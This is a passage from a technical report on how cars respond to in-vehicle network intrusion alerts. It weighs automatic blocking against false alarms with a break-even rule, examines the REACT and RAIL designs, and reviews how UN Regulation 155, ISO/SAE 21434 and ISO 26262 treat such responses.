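In Olufowobi and colleagues' design, the detector forces a compromised ECU into bus-off, and the ECU then reboots, which returns its software to the state its makers know and have tested best. The restart removes malicious code that exists only in working memory. It doesn't fix the weakness that let the intruder in or undo changes to the ECU's permanent storage, so the attack can continue afterwards, but the intruder still loses time.

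The ECU can restart at once, after a waiting period, or only if enough time has passed since the last restart. The third policy prevents an endless loop of restarts. For an ECU that needs repeated restarts, the researchers suggest turning on a dashboard light such as the check-engine light. Their design requires ECUs that reboot after bus-off, and they say ECUs with remote connections typically do not.

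They consider false alarms tolerable because only ECUs with remote connections restart, and in their model these are not safety-critical. An unnecessary restart of the radio annoys the driver and does no other harm. This argument depends on which bus the detector is on, because it reacts to a frame, and nothing in the frame proves which ECU sent it. On a bus that carries only the radio, the phone module and similar devices, a false alarm can affect only one of those. On a bus that also carries brake messages, the detector may destroy genuine brake frames and push the brake ECU into bus-off. The design was not meant to act on that ECU, which may have no procedure for recovering quickly.

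### Entering a safe state

A safe state is a mode, possibly with reduced function, in which a fault no longer creates unreasonable risk. To reach one, the system might switch off cruise control, limit the speed, or replace a suspect signal with a fixed cautious value. These responses act on the functions that use a message and leave the bus traffic alone, so they need no error frames or extra wiring. A detector that takes 25 ms can still trigger them.

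Cars already switch to fallbacks without an intrusion detector. The Jeep's brake ECU switched off collision prevention when it received contradictory messages, and *can-train-and-test* lists a return to fail-safe settings as the effect of an attack that stops ECUs from communicating. Most of the other responses can also trigger a fallback, because a receiver that stops getting a message will eventually time out. If it tolerates three missed updates of a message sent every 10 ms, it will keep operating normally through a 12 ms bus-off but switch to its fallback 30 ms after a permanent one begins.

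Acting on a wrong alert takes a working function away from the driver, often while it is in use. Losing cruise control on an empty road is a nuisance, but losing power steering in a bend can cause a crash, and so can handing an automated car back to a driver who is looking elsewhere. Some functions must be fail-operational, which means they have no safe way to stop. Olufowobi and colleagues name airbags and collision avoidance as features that must keep working in the worst conditions, yet the Jeep lost collision prevention.

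The manufacturer has designed and tested the fallback for a missing message, because wires break and ECUs fail in ordinary use. But partial responses can create situations that ordinary faults rarely do. If a gateway blocks the wheel speeds on one bus but not another, the brake ECU and the dashboard may work from different speeds, and neither will report a fault.

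## Deciding which alerts justify automatic action

A car that acts on a false alert can lose a message, an ECU or a function it needs, while one that ignores a true alert leaves the intruder in control. Researchers disagree about which mistake is worse and whether a car should make this decision without a person.

### The dispute over autonomous response

The main argument for letting the car respond by itself is speed. *REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) argues that a security operations centre can't respond in near real time because its analysts need time to decide, each car collects terabytes of data, and hundreds of cars in one neighbourhood may be sending data at once. It cites a warning from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that responding to a highly critical attack could take days or even weeks. In the meantime, the car must either keep running with a compromised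 component or suspend one that it may need.

An intruder can also cut the connection to the centre. *Advanced IDPS Architecture for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kalli Valappil, Vogel and colleagues at Bosch and the Technical University of Munich) gives this as a reason for deciding on reactions inside the car. The driver is a poor substitute for an analyst because, as *Red-Zone* (Hamad, Tsantekidis and Prevelakis, 2019) points out, a driver has to watch the road and may not understand the attack or the right response to it. *Intrusion Response System for Vehicles* (2021), by the same three researchers, argues that in a vehicle the response matters as much as the detection.

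Time pressure is greatest for messages that cars exchange by radio. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, describes cars that broadcast their position, speed and braking ten times a second. A false report of hard braking ahead can make an automated car brake within about 100 milliseconds, which leaves no time to consult a person.

The argument against automatic action is that a mistaken response can itself be dangerous. According to Packt's *Network intrusion detection and prevention (NIDP)*, a guide for engineers, an office network can tolerate a false positive that closes a connection. In a car, wrongly blocking a message with safety data makes the system's behaviour unpredictable and can disable a safety function, so the guide makes eliminating false positives a high priority. *can-train-and-test* lists the suppression of brake messages among the attacks that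 could endanger the occupants and anyone nearby. A defence that blocks genuine brake messages has the same effect. Hossain and Moriano add that frequent false alarms erode trust in the detector.

Several of these researchers accept both arguments. Medam wants a decision within milliseconds but considers dropping a real emergency alert a safety failure. The *Red-Zone* paper calls for a response before an attack takes effect, but acknowledges that this risks reacting to false positives, which stricter security rules make more likely.

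Speed is a good reason for automatic action, since nothing outside the car can stop a forged steering command in time. But it doesn't show that the car's own detector is reliable enough to make that decision. Many attacks are slow enough for people to handle. If thieves start targeting one model, the manufacturer can study the first thefts and send every car of that model a new gateway rule within days or weeks. For fast attacks, the decision depends on how likely the alert is to be true and how much harm would come from acting on a false alert or ignoring a true one.

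### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that an alert reflects a real attack. Let L_false be the loss from acting when there is no attack, and L_miss the loss from waiting when there is one. Then

expected loss from acting = (1 − p) × L_false

expected loss from waiting = p × L_miss

Acting is better when p × L_miss is greater than (1 − p) × L_false. Adding p × L_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two losses gives the rule:

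act when p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

L_miss includes only the harm that the response would prevent. If the response comes too late or would do some damage during a real attack, L_miss is smaller and the threshold is higher.

In the examples below, all the losses are invented.

When an alert flags the message that switches on the reversing light, the car can discard it. Discarding a genuine message makes the car reverse without the light, while accepting a forged one makes it drive forward with the light on. These errors are minor and about equally bad, so the car should discard the message if it is more than 50% likely to be forged.

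**Power steering at speed.** Suppose an alert on the motorway indicates that someone is forging steering commands. A real attack would cause a crash half the time, and a sudden loss of steering assistance would cause one 5% of the time. Switching off the assistance then causes 5 crashes per 100 false alerts and prevents 45 per 100 true ones, so it reduces crashes overall only if more than 10% of alerts are true. The car could instead keep assisting the driver but ignore steering requests from other ECUs. The driver would lose lane keeping, which might cause one crash per 1,000 false alerts. That lowers the threshold to 0.2%.

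When an alert flags the "key validated" message on a parked car, the car can refuse to start. A false alert costs the owner a €100 call-out, and a missed theft costs €30,000, so refusing to start has the lower expected cost when the probability of theft is above about 0.33%.

The last column of the table gives the limit on false alarms that each threshold implies. We calculated these limits with Bayes' rule, assuming that one car-hour in a million includes an attack and that the detector catches every attack.

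| Response | L_false | L_miss | Act if p exceeds | Highest tolerable false alarms per million car-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the reversing-light message | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Switch off steering assistance | 5 | 45 | 10% | 9 |
| Ignore steering requests from other ECUs | 0.1 | 49.9 | 0.2% | about 500 |
| Refuse to start a parked car | €100 | €30,000 | 0.33% | 300 |

The threshold for automatic action depends on the ratio of the losses, not their size, so the least serious case has the highest threshold. Alerts from an excellent detector, with 100 false alarms per million car-hours and about 1% of alerts correct, could justify ignoring steering requests or refusing to start, but not discarding the reversing-light message. Alerts from a detector that raises 72 false alarms per hour of driving don't justify automatic action in any of the four cases.

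The choice of response can matter more than the accuracy of the detector. Ignoring steering requests and switching off the assistance both stop the forged commands, but about 55 times as many false alarms are acceptable when the system ignores the requests.

The result also depends on the base rate of attacks. Thieves already forge messages on parked cars, while the remote attack on the Jeep's steering was a demonstration by researchers. If attacks on steering at speed are a thousand times rarer than the table assumes, the limit for ignoring steering requests falls from 500 false alarms per million car-hours to 0.5. A manufacturer can't calculate the limit precisely without knowing the base rate.

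The rule also assumes that acting on a true alert helps, but it doesn't always. Serag and colleagues give the example of a brake ECU that is attacking the infotainment system. Forcing the brake ECU off the bus would stop the attack, but the car would lose its brake messages, which matter more than infotainment. An intruder might also stage an obvious attack to provoke a harmful response. In both cases the alert is correct but L_miss is negative, so no value of p justifies the response.

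### How REACT chooses a response

REACT is the most detailed published attempt to decide, inside a car, which alerts justify automatic action. It takes alerts from a detector and, in seven steps, selects one of 33 responses, ranging from extra logging to isolating an ECU.

1. The detector reports where the attack came from, what it hit and what it did. REACT sorts the effect into five types: altered information, altered timing, disclosed information, an unavailable system or altered behaviour. Hamad and colleagues classify effects because a new attack may match no known pattern but will still have a recognisable effect.
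2. REACT scores the impact of the attack as I = w_S·S + w_F·F + w_O·O + w_P·P + w_E·E. The letters stand for safety, finance, operation, privacy and environment, and each w is an adjustable weight. Each score is 0, 1, 10 or 100. In the prototype, the environment score depends only on speed: 0 below 30 km/h, 1 from 30, 10 from 50 and 100 from 75 km/h.
3. It lists the responses that suit the type of effect. Safe mode, for example, is available for altered behaviour and for an unavailable system. General responses such as dropping packets, notifying the operations centre or doing nothing are always available.
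4. Each response has a cost, c = w_A·A + w_Perf·Perf, where A is the loss of availability and Perf the loss of performance. It also has a benefit, b, which uses the same four scores as the impact without the environment. Experts set the initial values.
5. Linear programming, a method for finding the best option under constraints, picks the response with the highest benefit. The constraints are that the cost must be below the impact and that REACT must choose exactly one response.
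6. REACT checks whether the chosen response is possible. Switching to a backup sensor, for example, requires a backup sensor. If the precondition fails, REACT deletes that response and chooses again. "No action" is always possible, so the search always ends.
7. The affected ECUs carry out the response until a stop condition applies, such as a time limit or the return of normal behaviour. After a set time, REACT asks the detector whether the attack is over. If it isn't, REACT divides the benefit scores of the failed response by ten and starts again. If the response worked, REACT varies its weights at random by up to 20%, so that attackers can't predict the next one.

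Because REACT must choose exactly one response, the optimisation in step 5 only has to discard every response whose cost is too high and choose the best of the rest. A short loop could do this without a linear-programming library.

Hamad and colleagues tested REACT's response selection on a Raspberry Pi 4 with two scenarios. In one, a manipulated image deceives the front camera of a car travelling at 70 km/h and changes the car's acceleration. In the other, a parked car's infotainment system leaks information. The slowest method took about 30 milliseconds on average to choose a response. Adding the 25 milliseconds that Rajapaksha's detector needed to raise an alert gives about 55 milliseconds, during which about 110 frames cross a busy bus. REACT could therefore switch off a function in time to limit an attack, but it could not stop the first forged frames.

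The researchers also tried choosing the lowest-cost response, but this method kept selecting the same response however often it had failed. A third method, a weighted sum of the criteria, sometimes selected a response that cost more than the attack. The researchers recommend maximising the benefit.

Speed did not change which response each method chose in either scenario, although the impact in the camera scenario rose from 200 for a stationary car to 210 at 50 km/h and 300 at 100 km/h. Hamad and colleagues attribute this to the high impact of both attacks and suggest adjusting the weights.

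A more basic problem seems to be that the formulas can only allow more drastic responses as speed rises. Speed raises the impact, which is the upper limit on cost, but not the cost of restarting or isolating an ECU, even though losing a function at 100 km/h is usually more dangerous than losing it in a driveway. If the cost weights are 1, the highest possible cost is 200 and the next highest is 110. The infotainment scenario's lowest impact of 120 therefore already allows every response except those with the worst score for both availability and performance.

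The researchers decided in advance whether each response would succeed, so the experiment did not test whether any response works. They left carrying out the responses on real ECUs to future work.

### What REACT does with a false alert

Hamad and colleagues treat the detector as a trusted black box that needs no "additional false-positive handling", so REACT has no variable for the probability that an alert is true. The measured false-alarm rates of learned CAN detectors are too high to justify that trust.

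The camera alert could be false if the detector mistook an unusual but genuine scene for an attack. REACT's preferred response to the alert was safe mode. If the detector still flags the scene at the next check, REACT treats safe mode as having failed and tries another response. In a test of five failures in a row, the later choices included killing the processes that run the camera and the acceleration control. A persistent false alarm could therefore trigger one drastic response after another, and false alarms tend to persist while their cause lasts.

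The break-even rule suggests a simple repair, which is to multiply the impact by p and require

c < p × I

This is the same rule in different notation. The car pays the cost c whether the alert is true or false, so L_false is c, and L_miss is I − c if the response stops the attack completely. The threshold is then c / I. Hamad and colleagues define a cost score of 0 as negligible and 100 as severe, so the costs and impacts are on roughly the same scale. In the camera scenario at 70 km/h, the impact is 210:

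| Cost of the response | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 48% |

If only 1% of alerts are correct, the only justified responses are those with a penalty of 2 or less, such as logging or notifying the operations centre. A designer could also make the penalty increase with the vehicle's speed for responses that disable a function.

The repair would still need a value for p, which a detector's raw score doesn't provide. The detector might give a score of 0.95 to most emergency stops and to very few attacks. A manufacturer would have to estimate p from the false-alarm rate on long ordinary drives and a guess at the base rate. But for some kinds of evidence, p is so high that REACT's assumption is nearly correct.

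### Evidence strong enough to act on

If a frame's authentication tag fails the check, the sender probably did not have the key. Serag and colleagues describe designs in which a central monitor shares a different key with each ECU, checks the tags and destroys failing frames before receivers accept them. They rate this approach's false positive rate as very low. A receiver that checks tags itself can respond even more gently by ignoring the frame, which changes nothing on the bus and raises no error counter.

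An ECU also has strong evidence of spoofing when it receives a frame with its own ID that it did not send. Software on the ECU can check for this, as in the Parrot system, but Serag and colleagues consider a secure transceiver the most effective way to do so. This dedicated chip between the ECU and the wires is configured with its ECU's IDs and destroys any frame from elsewhere that uses one of them, without relying on the ECU's software.

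The third case is a frame with an unlisted ID arriving at a gateway. The gateway can block the frame without classifying it as an attack, because unlisted IDs aren't permitted to pass.

| Evidence | What it shows | Usual cause of a false alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed authentication | The sender lacks the right key | A replacement ECU with the wrong key | A compromised ECU that has the key |
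| An ECU's own ID sent by another node | Another node is using the ID | Two ECUs set up with the same ID, or a workshop tool | False values from the ECU itself |
| An unlisted ID at a gateway | The message may not cross | An out-of-date list | Forged frames under a permitted ID |
| A voltage that doesn't match the ID's owner | Another node probably sent the frame | Temperature, a new battery, a repair | False values from the ECU itself |
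| A high anomaly score | The traffic is unusual | Any driving missing from the training data | Attacks that resemble normal traffic |

False alarms in the first three rows come mostly from mistakes in setting up the car, which recur with every message and therefore show up in a short test. No such test can reveal the false alarms from an anomaly score, because the score depends on how and where people drive. The evidence in the first three rows also identifies a particular frame, so the car can act against that frame alone.

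Voltage evidence is a borderline case for automatic action. Serag and colleagues judge that some voltage-based detectors now have few enough false positives to be combined with frame destruction. The risk of poisoned updates remains. A car could reasonably destroy frames on voltage evidence alone for IDs that no essential function uses, and require a second kind of evidence for the rest.

Strong evidence may also be available before any forged frame reaches the bus. In an attack on a Tesla analysed by Kalli Valappil and colleagues, the intruders set up a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, exploited the car's browser and took full control of its operating system. They then switched off a security module and rewrote the gateway's software before sending messages that affected the brakes and steering. If the alert is false, a car that stops the browser at the second step loses web access for a while, whereas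 one that waits until the last step has to interfere with brake messages.

The prototype runs only programs on a fixed list and limits which files each program may open. In tests on a virtual Linux system, it blocked unlisted programs and caught deliberately planted memory errors, but the researchers could not reproduce the full Tesla attack. The memory protections slowed the test program by 9% to 28%, depending on the type.

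The same paper criticises the AUTOSAR component that collects security events from a car's software because it can buffer and filter events but can't confirm an intrusion. The researchers add two stages. Detection engines compare the filtered events with known attack patterns, and a forensic unit, which they have yet to build, would confirm the intrusion and propose a reaction suited to the ECU's safety level. They chose rules and patterns over anomaly detection because anomaly detection is complex and has limited accuracy. They also run the detector in a protected area of the processor, so that an intruder who takes over the rest of the ECU can't tamper with its reports. That protection is essential if alerts trigger actions, because an intruder could otherwise cause an action by forging an alert instead of a message.

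### Responding in stages

A car can respond to an alert with measures short of blocking a message. The *Red-Zone* design adds an observation period between normal and forbidden behaviour. When a program on an ECU breaks its security policy, the system lets it continue but records its communications, restricts them and signals other components to trust it less. Meanwhile, the system can start a healthy copy of the program on another ECU. It kills the suspect program only if the program crosses a final limit.

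Starting a copy of a program before killing it greatly lowers the probability of attack needed to justify the kill. Killing a program that has no replacement may do serious harm if the alert is false. Once a copy is running, the loss from a false alert (L_false) is much smaller. The observation period also gives the detector more evidence, but it suits only attacks that develop gradually.

Medam's design for radio messages uses four outcomes: accept, drop, quarantine and escalate. The car has 10 milliseconds to choose. When it is unsure, it escalates to a roadside unit, which has up to 50 milliseconds to compare reports from several vehicles with what their sensors detect. The total stays below the 100 milliseconds between messages. Medam does not test the design, and on a CAN bus there would be no time to escalate.

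Another graded approach is RAIL, the system in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*. RAIL ignores CAN frames and monitors what the car does. It combines three risk scores between 0 and 1: how far the car's path departs from the planned curve, how soon it will hit something, and how unusual the readings from its laser scanner are. The combined score is

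risk = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁) × (1 − w₂r₂) × (1 − w₃r₃)

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, one score at its maximum gives a risk of 0.33, and all three give 0.70. When the risk exceeds a threshold, RAIL mixes the planned action a with a cautious one ã, such as braking a little or limiting the steering:

executed action = (1 − α) × a + α × ã

The share α grows with the risk, and a human can override the result at any time. A brief false alarm therefore changes the car's motion only slightly. RAIL also doesn't have to distinguish an intruder from a broken part, since the cautious action suits both.

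In a driving simulator, RAIL completed 85% of test drives. An attack that added false steering or acceleration of up to half the full range for 5 seconds in every 30 reduced the success rate to 68%, and the attack still succeeded in 34% of cases. RAIL did better than the systems it was compared with, but a failure rate this high would be unacceptable on a road.

These ideas fit into a scheme of five steps for a CAN detector:

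| Step | What the car does | Harm if the alert is false | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Saves the traffic around the alert | Uses some storage | Any alert, including a single anomaly score |
| Report | Sends a summary to the operations centre | Takes up analysts' time | Anomalies that persist or recur across the fleet |
| Warn | Tells other ECUs, or gives the driver a simple instruction | Distracts the driver and erodes trust | Two detectors that rely on different evidence |
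| Restrict | Ignores remote steering requests, caps a message's rate or disables a convenience function | Removes a function the car can do without | Strong evidence, or weaker evidence if the loss is very small |
| Block | Discards or destroys frames, or isolates an ECU | Can remove a message or ECU the car needs | Failed authentication, an ECU's own ID from another node, or an unlisted ID at a gateway |

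The car doesn't have to go through the steps in order. A receiver should discard a frame with a wrong tag at once, and a gateway should never forward an unlisted ID. Warning the driver first would only add a distraction. An anomaly score that stays high for a long time should not by itself lead to blocking, since an emergency stop or a worn sensor can also keep it high.

Isolating an ECU needs more justification than discarding a frame, since the car has to identify the sender and then do without that ECU's other messages. For brake or steering ECUs, the car should therefore discard the forged frames and leave the ECU connected.

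Restricting and blocking, the two steps that change how the car behaves, also need a stop condition that does not depend on the detector. REACT's check does not meet this requirement, because it relies on the detector that raised the false alarm to determine whether the attack is over. A time limit is safer. The car could restore the function after a few seconds and restrict it again only if new evidence arrives. The number of repetitions also needs a cap, because an intruder could otherwise switch a function on and off by sending a few suspicious frames at regular intervals. Once the car reaches the cap, it should keep the function in whichever state is safer at that speed until the car stops.

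## What standards and regulations say about automatic responses

Even a manufacturer with evidence strong enough to act on has to satisfy regulators. UN Regulation 155, the most important of the rules, requires manufacturers to detect and prevent attacks. They can comply without letting a detector interfere with the bus, although engineers sometimes cite regulation as a reason to build automatic blocking into cars. Under the safety standards, any device that can stop a brake message is a possible cause of accidents.

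| Document | Legal force | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it | Cybersecurity of vehicle models and their manufacturers |
| GB 44495 (2024) | Binding in China | The same |
| NHTSA best practices (2022) | Voluntary, United States | The same |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Voluntary, but the usual way to show compliance with Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity engineering |
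| ISO 26262 (2018) | Voluntary, but general practice in the industry | Hazards from faulty electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Voluntary | Hazards from functions that work as designed but not well enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Voluntary | Safety of AI in vehicles |
| AUTOSAR intrusion detection (release R25-11) | Voluntary | Software that collects and reports security events |

### UN Regulation 155

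Regulation 155 works through type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it. In the EU it has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years, and then an approval for each vehicle type. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. A company that sells a detector therefore has no duties under the regulation, though its customers will pass some duties on to it by contract.

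The central duty is in paragraph 7.3.7 of *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The manufacturer must implement measures that detect and prevent attacks on vehicles of the type being approved, support its own monitoring, and provide data for forensic analysis of attempted or successful attacks. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not met this requirement.

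In UN Regulation No. 155, "prevent" covers more than blocking forged frames, according to an interpretation document from WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations. Italy's approval authority reproduces the document's 2022 version, paragraph by paragraph, in the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). Measures may sit in the vehicle or outside it, for example in the manufacturer's servers or the mobile network. They should mainly aim to stop attacks from succeeding, but measures that protect all vehicles of a type may also be introduced after an attack has happened and been analysed. By that reading, a gateway rule that the manufacturer sends out after a series of thefts counts as prevention.

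Annex 5 of the regulation pairs each threat with a mitigation, and the wording for CAN messages is surprisingly weak.

| Threat in Annex 5 | Mitigation for the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Malicious internal messages, such as CAN messages | Measures to detect them "should be considered" |
| Malicious diagnostic messages | The vehicle shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives |
| Denial of service, for example by flooding a CAN bus | The manufacturer shall employ measures to detect the attack and recover from it |
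| Falsified driving data, such as speed | Access control; comparing data from different sources could also help |
| Getting around network separation, for example through an unprotected gateway | Best practices for design and integration |

The regulation therefore calls for authentication against forged diagnostic requests, but only for considering detection of forged brake messages. Paragraph 7.3.4 partly closes this gap by requiring the manufacturer to protect the vehicle against every risk its risk assessment identifies, and to find another mitigation where the listed one is insufficient. A manufacturer that rates forged brake messages as a serious risk could hardly argue that logging an alert is enough, but it could still choose authentication or a stricter gateway over a detector that destroys frames.

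The flooding entry comes closest to requiring a response inside the car, because a vehicle cannot recover from a flood just by logging it. Either a cap on how fast an ECU may transmit or relays like those in the CANARY design would satisfy this entry without a learned detector.

### What the regulation requires after the sale

Most of the regulation's language about responding to attacks concerns the manufacturer's staff. The manufacturer's management system must include processes to monitor for, detect and respond to attacks. Monitoring must be continual, cover cars already on the road, and be able to find attacks in vehicle data and logs while respecting drivers' privacy rights. The manufacturer must mitigate threats that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work.

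The interpretation document leaves the length of a reasonable timeframe to the manufacturer, which has to justify it. Different situations may have different timeframes, including time to decide on a reaction and time to carry it out. As evidence, a manufacturer can show which triggers lead to action, which response options it would use under which conditions, and that it has rehearsed the procedures. An engineer who wants automatic responses could document them here in a table that lists the response each kind of evidence permits. The regulation does not prohibit this.

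### What it leaves out about false alarms

The regulation defines risk as the potential that a threat will exploit vulnerabilities of a vehicle and thereby cause harm. This covers harm from a false alarm that an intruder provokes, but not harm from a detector mistaking an emergency stop for an attack, because in that case no threat has exploited a vulnerability. The manufacturer's risk assessment therefore has to cover the first case but can omit the second, although the result for the passengers is the same.

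The testing requirement has the same bias. Before approval, the manufacturer must test whether its security measures are effective. A device that destroys every forged frame in the test would pass, and the regulation sets no limit on how many genuine frames it may destroy in normal driving.

Approval tests are also short. Under the Italian procedure, the technical service has at most two days to repeat physical tests on a vehicle. Even 48 hours of driving without a false alarm would only rule out rates above about one in 16 hours. The procedure gives the vehicle 0, 1 or 2 points on each of eight requirements, and none of these points depends on a false alarm rate. A vehicle fails if it gets any zero or averages below 1.7, so it can drop a point on at most two requirements.

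Two provisions do give manufacturers reason to be cautious about automatic responses. Under paragraph 7.1.1, the regulation cannot restrict the requirements of other UN regulations, including Regulation 13-H on the brakes of light vehicles. If a defence reduced braking below what 13-H requires, the car would not comply, whatever the security reason. The interpretation document also suggests that manufacturers consider the safety goals of the systems they protect when deciding how to treat a risk, and refers them to PAS 11281, a British code of practice on how security affects safety.

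### Changes under discussion in 2026

The regulation is being amended, but on other matters. Proposals from spring 2026 would exempt some low-risk equipment that converters add to finished vehicles and allow separate approval of components, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A British proposal deals with automated cars that receive commands from a fleet operator whose systems are under attack. Later in 2026, the responsible UN working party adopted a clarification of the regulation's scope as draft Supplement 4, and WP.29 is due to vote on it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

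Two of the open items could matter for intrusion detection. Separate approval, which would let a supplier have a detector or a protective chip assessed on its own, was still under discussion in September. Participants were also invited to consider a general refresh of Annex 5, according to the minutes of that meeting summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). A refresh would be the obvious time to strengthen the entry on CAN messages and add a condition that a defence must not endanger the people in the car.

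### China and the United States

China's mandatory standard GB 44495 has applied to new models since 1 January 2026 and will apply to models approved earlier from 2028. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system, but its technical requirements and test methods are more detailed. The vehicle must recognise denial-of-service attacks on its communication channels and deal with them, and it must log important security events. This gives manufacturers more reason than Regulation 155 does to build some response into the car. But simply counting messages detects floods more reliably than any other attack, so the standard's denial-of-service requirement does not require acting on anomaly scores.

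The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. NHTSA's voluntary *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) recommends layered protection for safety-critical systems, timely detection, rapid response to incidents in the field, and designs that allow quick recovery. These recommendations are too general to settle whether a car should destroy a frame.

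The recall power probably matters more. A demonstrated attack was enough to prompt the Jeep recall. A defence that silenced a genuine brake ECU could also lead to a recall, and the manufacturer would have created that defect itself.

### ISO/SAE 21434 and the meaning of incident response

ISO/SAE 21434 describes how a company should do cybersecurity engineering, from the first concept to the end of support. Regulation 155 does not require companies to follow the standard, but the regulation's interpretation document refers to the standard's clauses for nearly every requirement. Two parts of the standard are relevant to automatic responses.

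The first is threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list what an attacker could damage, rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy (the four categories REACT borrowed for its scores), and rate how feasible each attack path is. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. The engineers derive a risk value from impact and feasibility, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. Forged brake messages have a high safety impact, so the engineers will probably choose to reduce the risk, and one possible requirement is "destroy forged brake frames". The calculation does not include the probability that the defence itself makes a mistake.

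The second part covers vehicles in use. Suppose 40 cars of one model report too many wheel-speed frames in one week:

1. Monitoring collects the reports, along with other information such as researchers' publications.
2. Triage compares them with triggers that the company defined in advance. Information that turns out to be relevant to its vehicles becomes a cybersecurity event.
3. Evaluation looks for a weakness behind the event. Analysts might find a diagnostic dongle that sends wheel-speed frames.
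4. Vulnerability analysis establishes whether an attacker could exploit the weakness, and how badly.
5. If the company decides on incident response, it writes a plan with remedial actions, the people responsible, a communication plan, a way to track progress and criteria for closing the incident.

People take all these steps, over days or weeks. In this standard, "response" means an organisation's response to an incident in the field, while in the intrusion response literature it means what a car does within milliseconds. An automatic response in the car therefore does not fulfil the standard's incident response clause, even if a supplier advertises it that way.

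ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to set up communication between cybersecurity and related disciplines such as functional safety. The harm a defence could cause should come up in those discussions, but the standard does not prescribe how to weigh it against the harm from an attack.

### ISO 26262 and the hazards of a blocking device

ISO 26262 is the main standard for functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electronic systems. Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they rate each malfunction in each driving situation for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (how common the situation is, E0 to E4) and controllability (how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid harm, C0 to C3). These ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. If no rating is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8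 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while a lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

The ratings below are illustrative.

| What happens when a defence blocks genuine messages | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car with fully electronic brakes loses the driver's brake request | 3 | 4 | 3 | ASIL D |
| Stability control loses the wheel speeds on a wet bend | 3 | 3 | 2 | ASIL B |
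| The wipers stop in heavy rain | 2 | 3 | 2 | ASIL A |

Exposure covers only how often the driving situation occurs. The ASIL does not depend on the probability of a fault or an attack, so a rare false alarm gets the same level as a frequent one.

The level then applies to whatever could cause the hazard. If a detector shares a bus with brake messages and can send error frames, its software and hardware have to meet the ASIL of the most critical message it could destroy, unless the engineers can show that something else prevents that. A detector that only listens avoids most of this work, which is a strong practical reason to keep it passive. A company might therefore sensibly install a neural network as a monitor but not use the same network to block messages.

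For each hazard, engineers set a safety goal, such as "the car must not lose braking force without warning", and usually a safe state. They also estimate the fault tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and a dangerous event if nothing intervenes. If that interval is 100 ms, a receiver that waits 30 ms before switching to its fallback, as in the earlier example, leaves 70 ms for the fallback to take effect. For a fail-operational function, the designer has to provide a second source for the message instead.

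### Failure-rate targets and what they leave out

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware. They limit how often random failures, such as a broken transistor, may violate a safety goal, and set the minimum share of failures that the design must detect or make harmless.

| ASIL | Random hardware failures that violate the safety goal | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
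| B | below 1 in 10 million hours | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| C | below 1 in 10 million hours | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| D | below 1 in 100 million hours | at least 99% | at least 90% |

The single-point metric covers faults that could violate the safety goal on their own, and the latent metric covers hidden faults that become dangerous when a second fault occurs. For ASIL B, the targets are recommendations.

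These rates can be compared only roughly with false-alarm rates. The excellent detector in the earlier fleet example, with one false alarm in 10,000 car-hours, errs 10,000 times as often as the ASIL D target allows hardware to fail. In that fleet, the detector would raise 100 false alarms a day, while hardware at the ASIL D limit would violate a safety goal about once in 100 days. A rate of 72 false alarms per hour is about seven billion times the target.

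The comparison gives a sense of scale, but a detector's errors do not count towards the target. The target covers random hardware failures, whose rate engineers can estimate from tests and field data. A classifier that wrongly flags an emergency stop will flag the next identical one too. ISO 26262 treats such repeatable errors, including all software errors, as systematic, and controls them through reviews, coding rules and tests without assigning them a rate. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that its blocking device meets the ASIL D hardware target even if its neural network destroys genuine frames every day, so a buyer should also ask for the detector's false-positive rate.

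Many false alarms would not cause a dangerous event because they would delay a message by only a fraction of a millisecond. A fair comparison with the safety goal would count only false alarms that disable a function when the driver needs it.

Deliberate attacks also fall outside the targets, because an intruder does not act at random. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added a requirement for effective communication between functional safety and cybersecurity, with guidance in an annex on where the two interact. ISO/SAE 21434 has a matching provision. Both standards therefore leave the safety and cybersecurity teams to settle the conflict between blocking and braking together, and neither contains a rule for deciding it.

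### ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and correct software that makes mistakes

A false alarm usually happens while the hardware is working and the software is running as written. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", deals with such cases. It covers hazards that arise because a function's specification is incomplete or its performance is limited, for example when a camera system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes.

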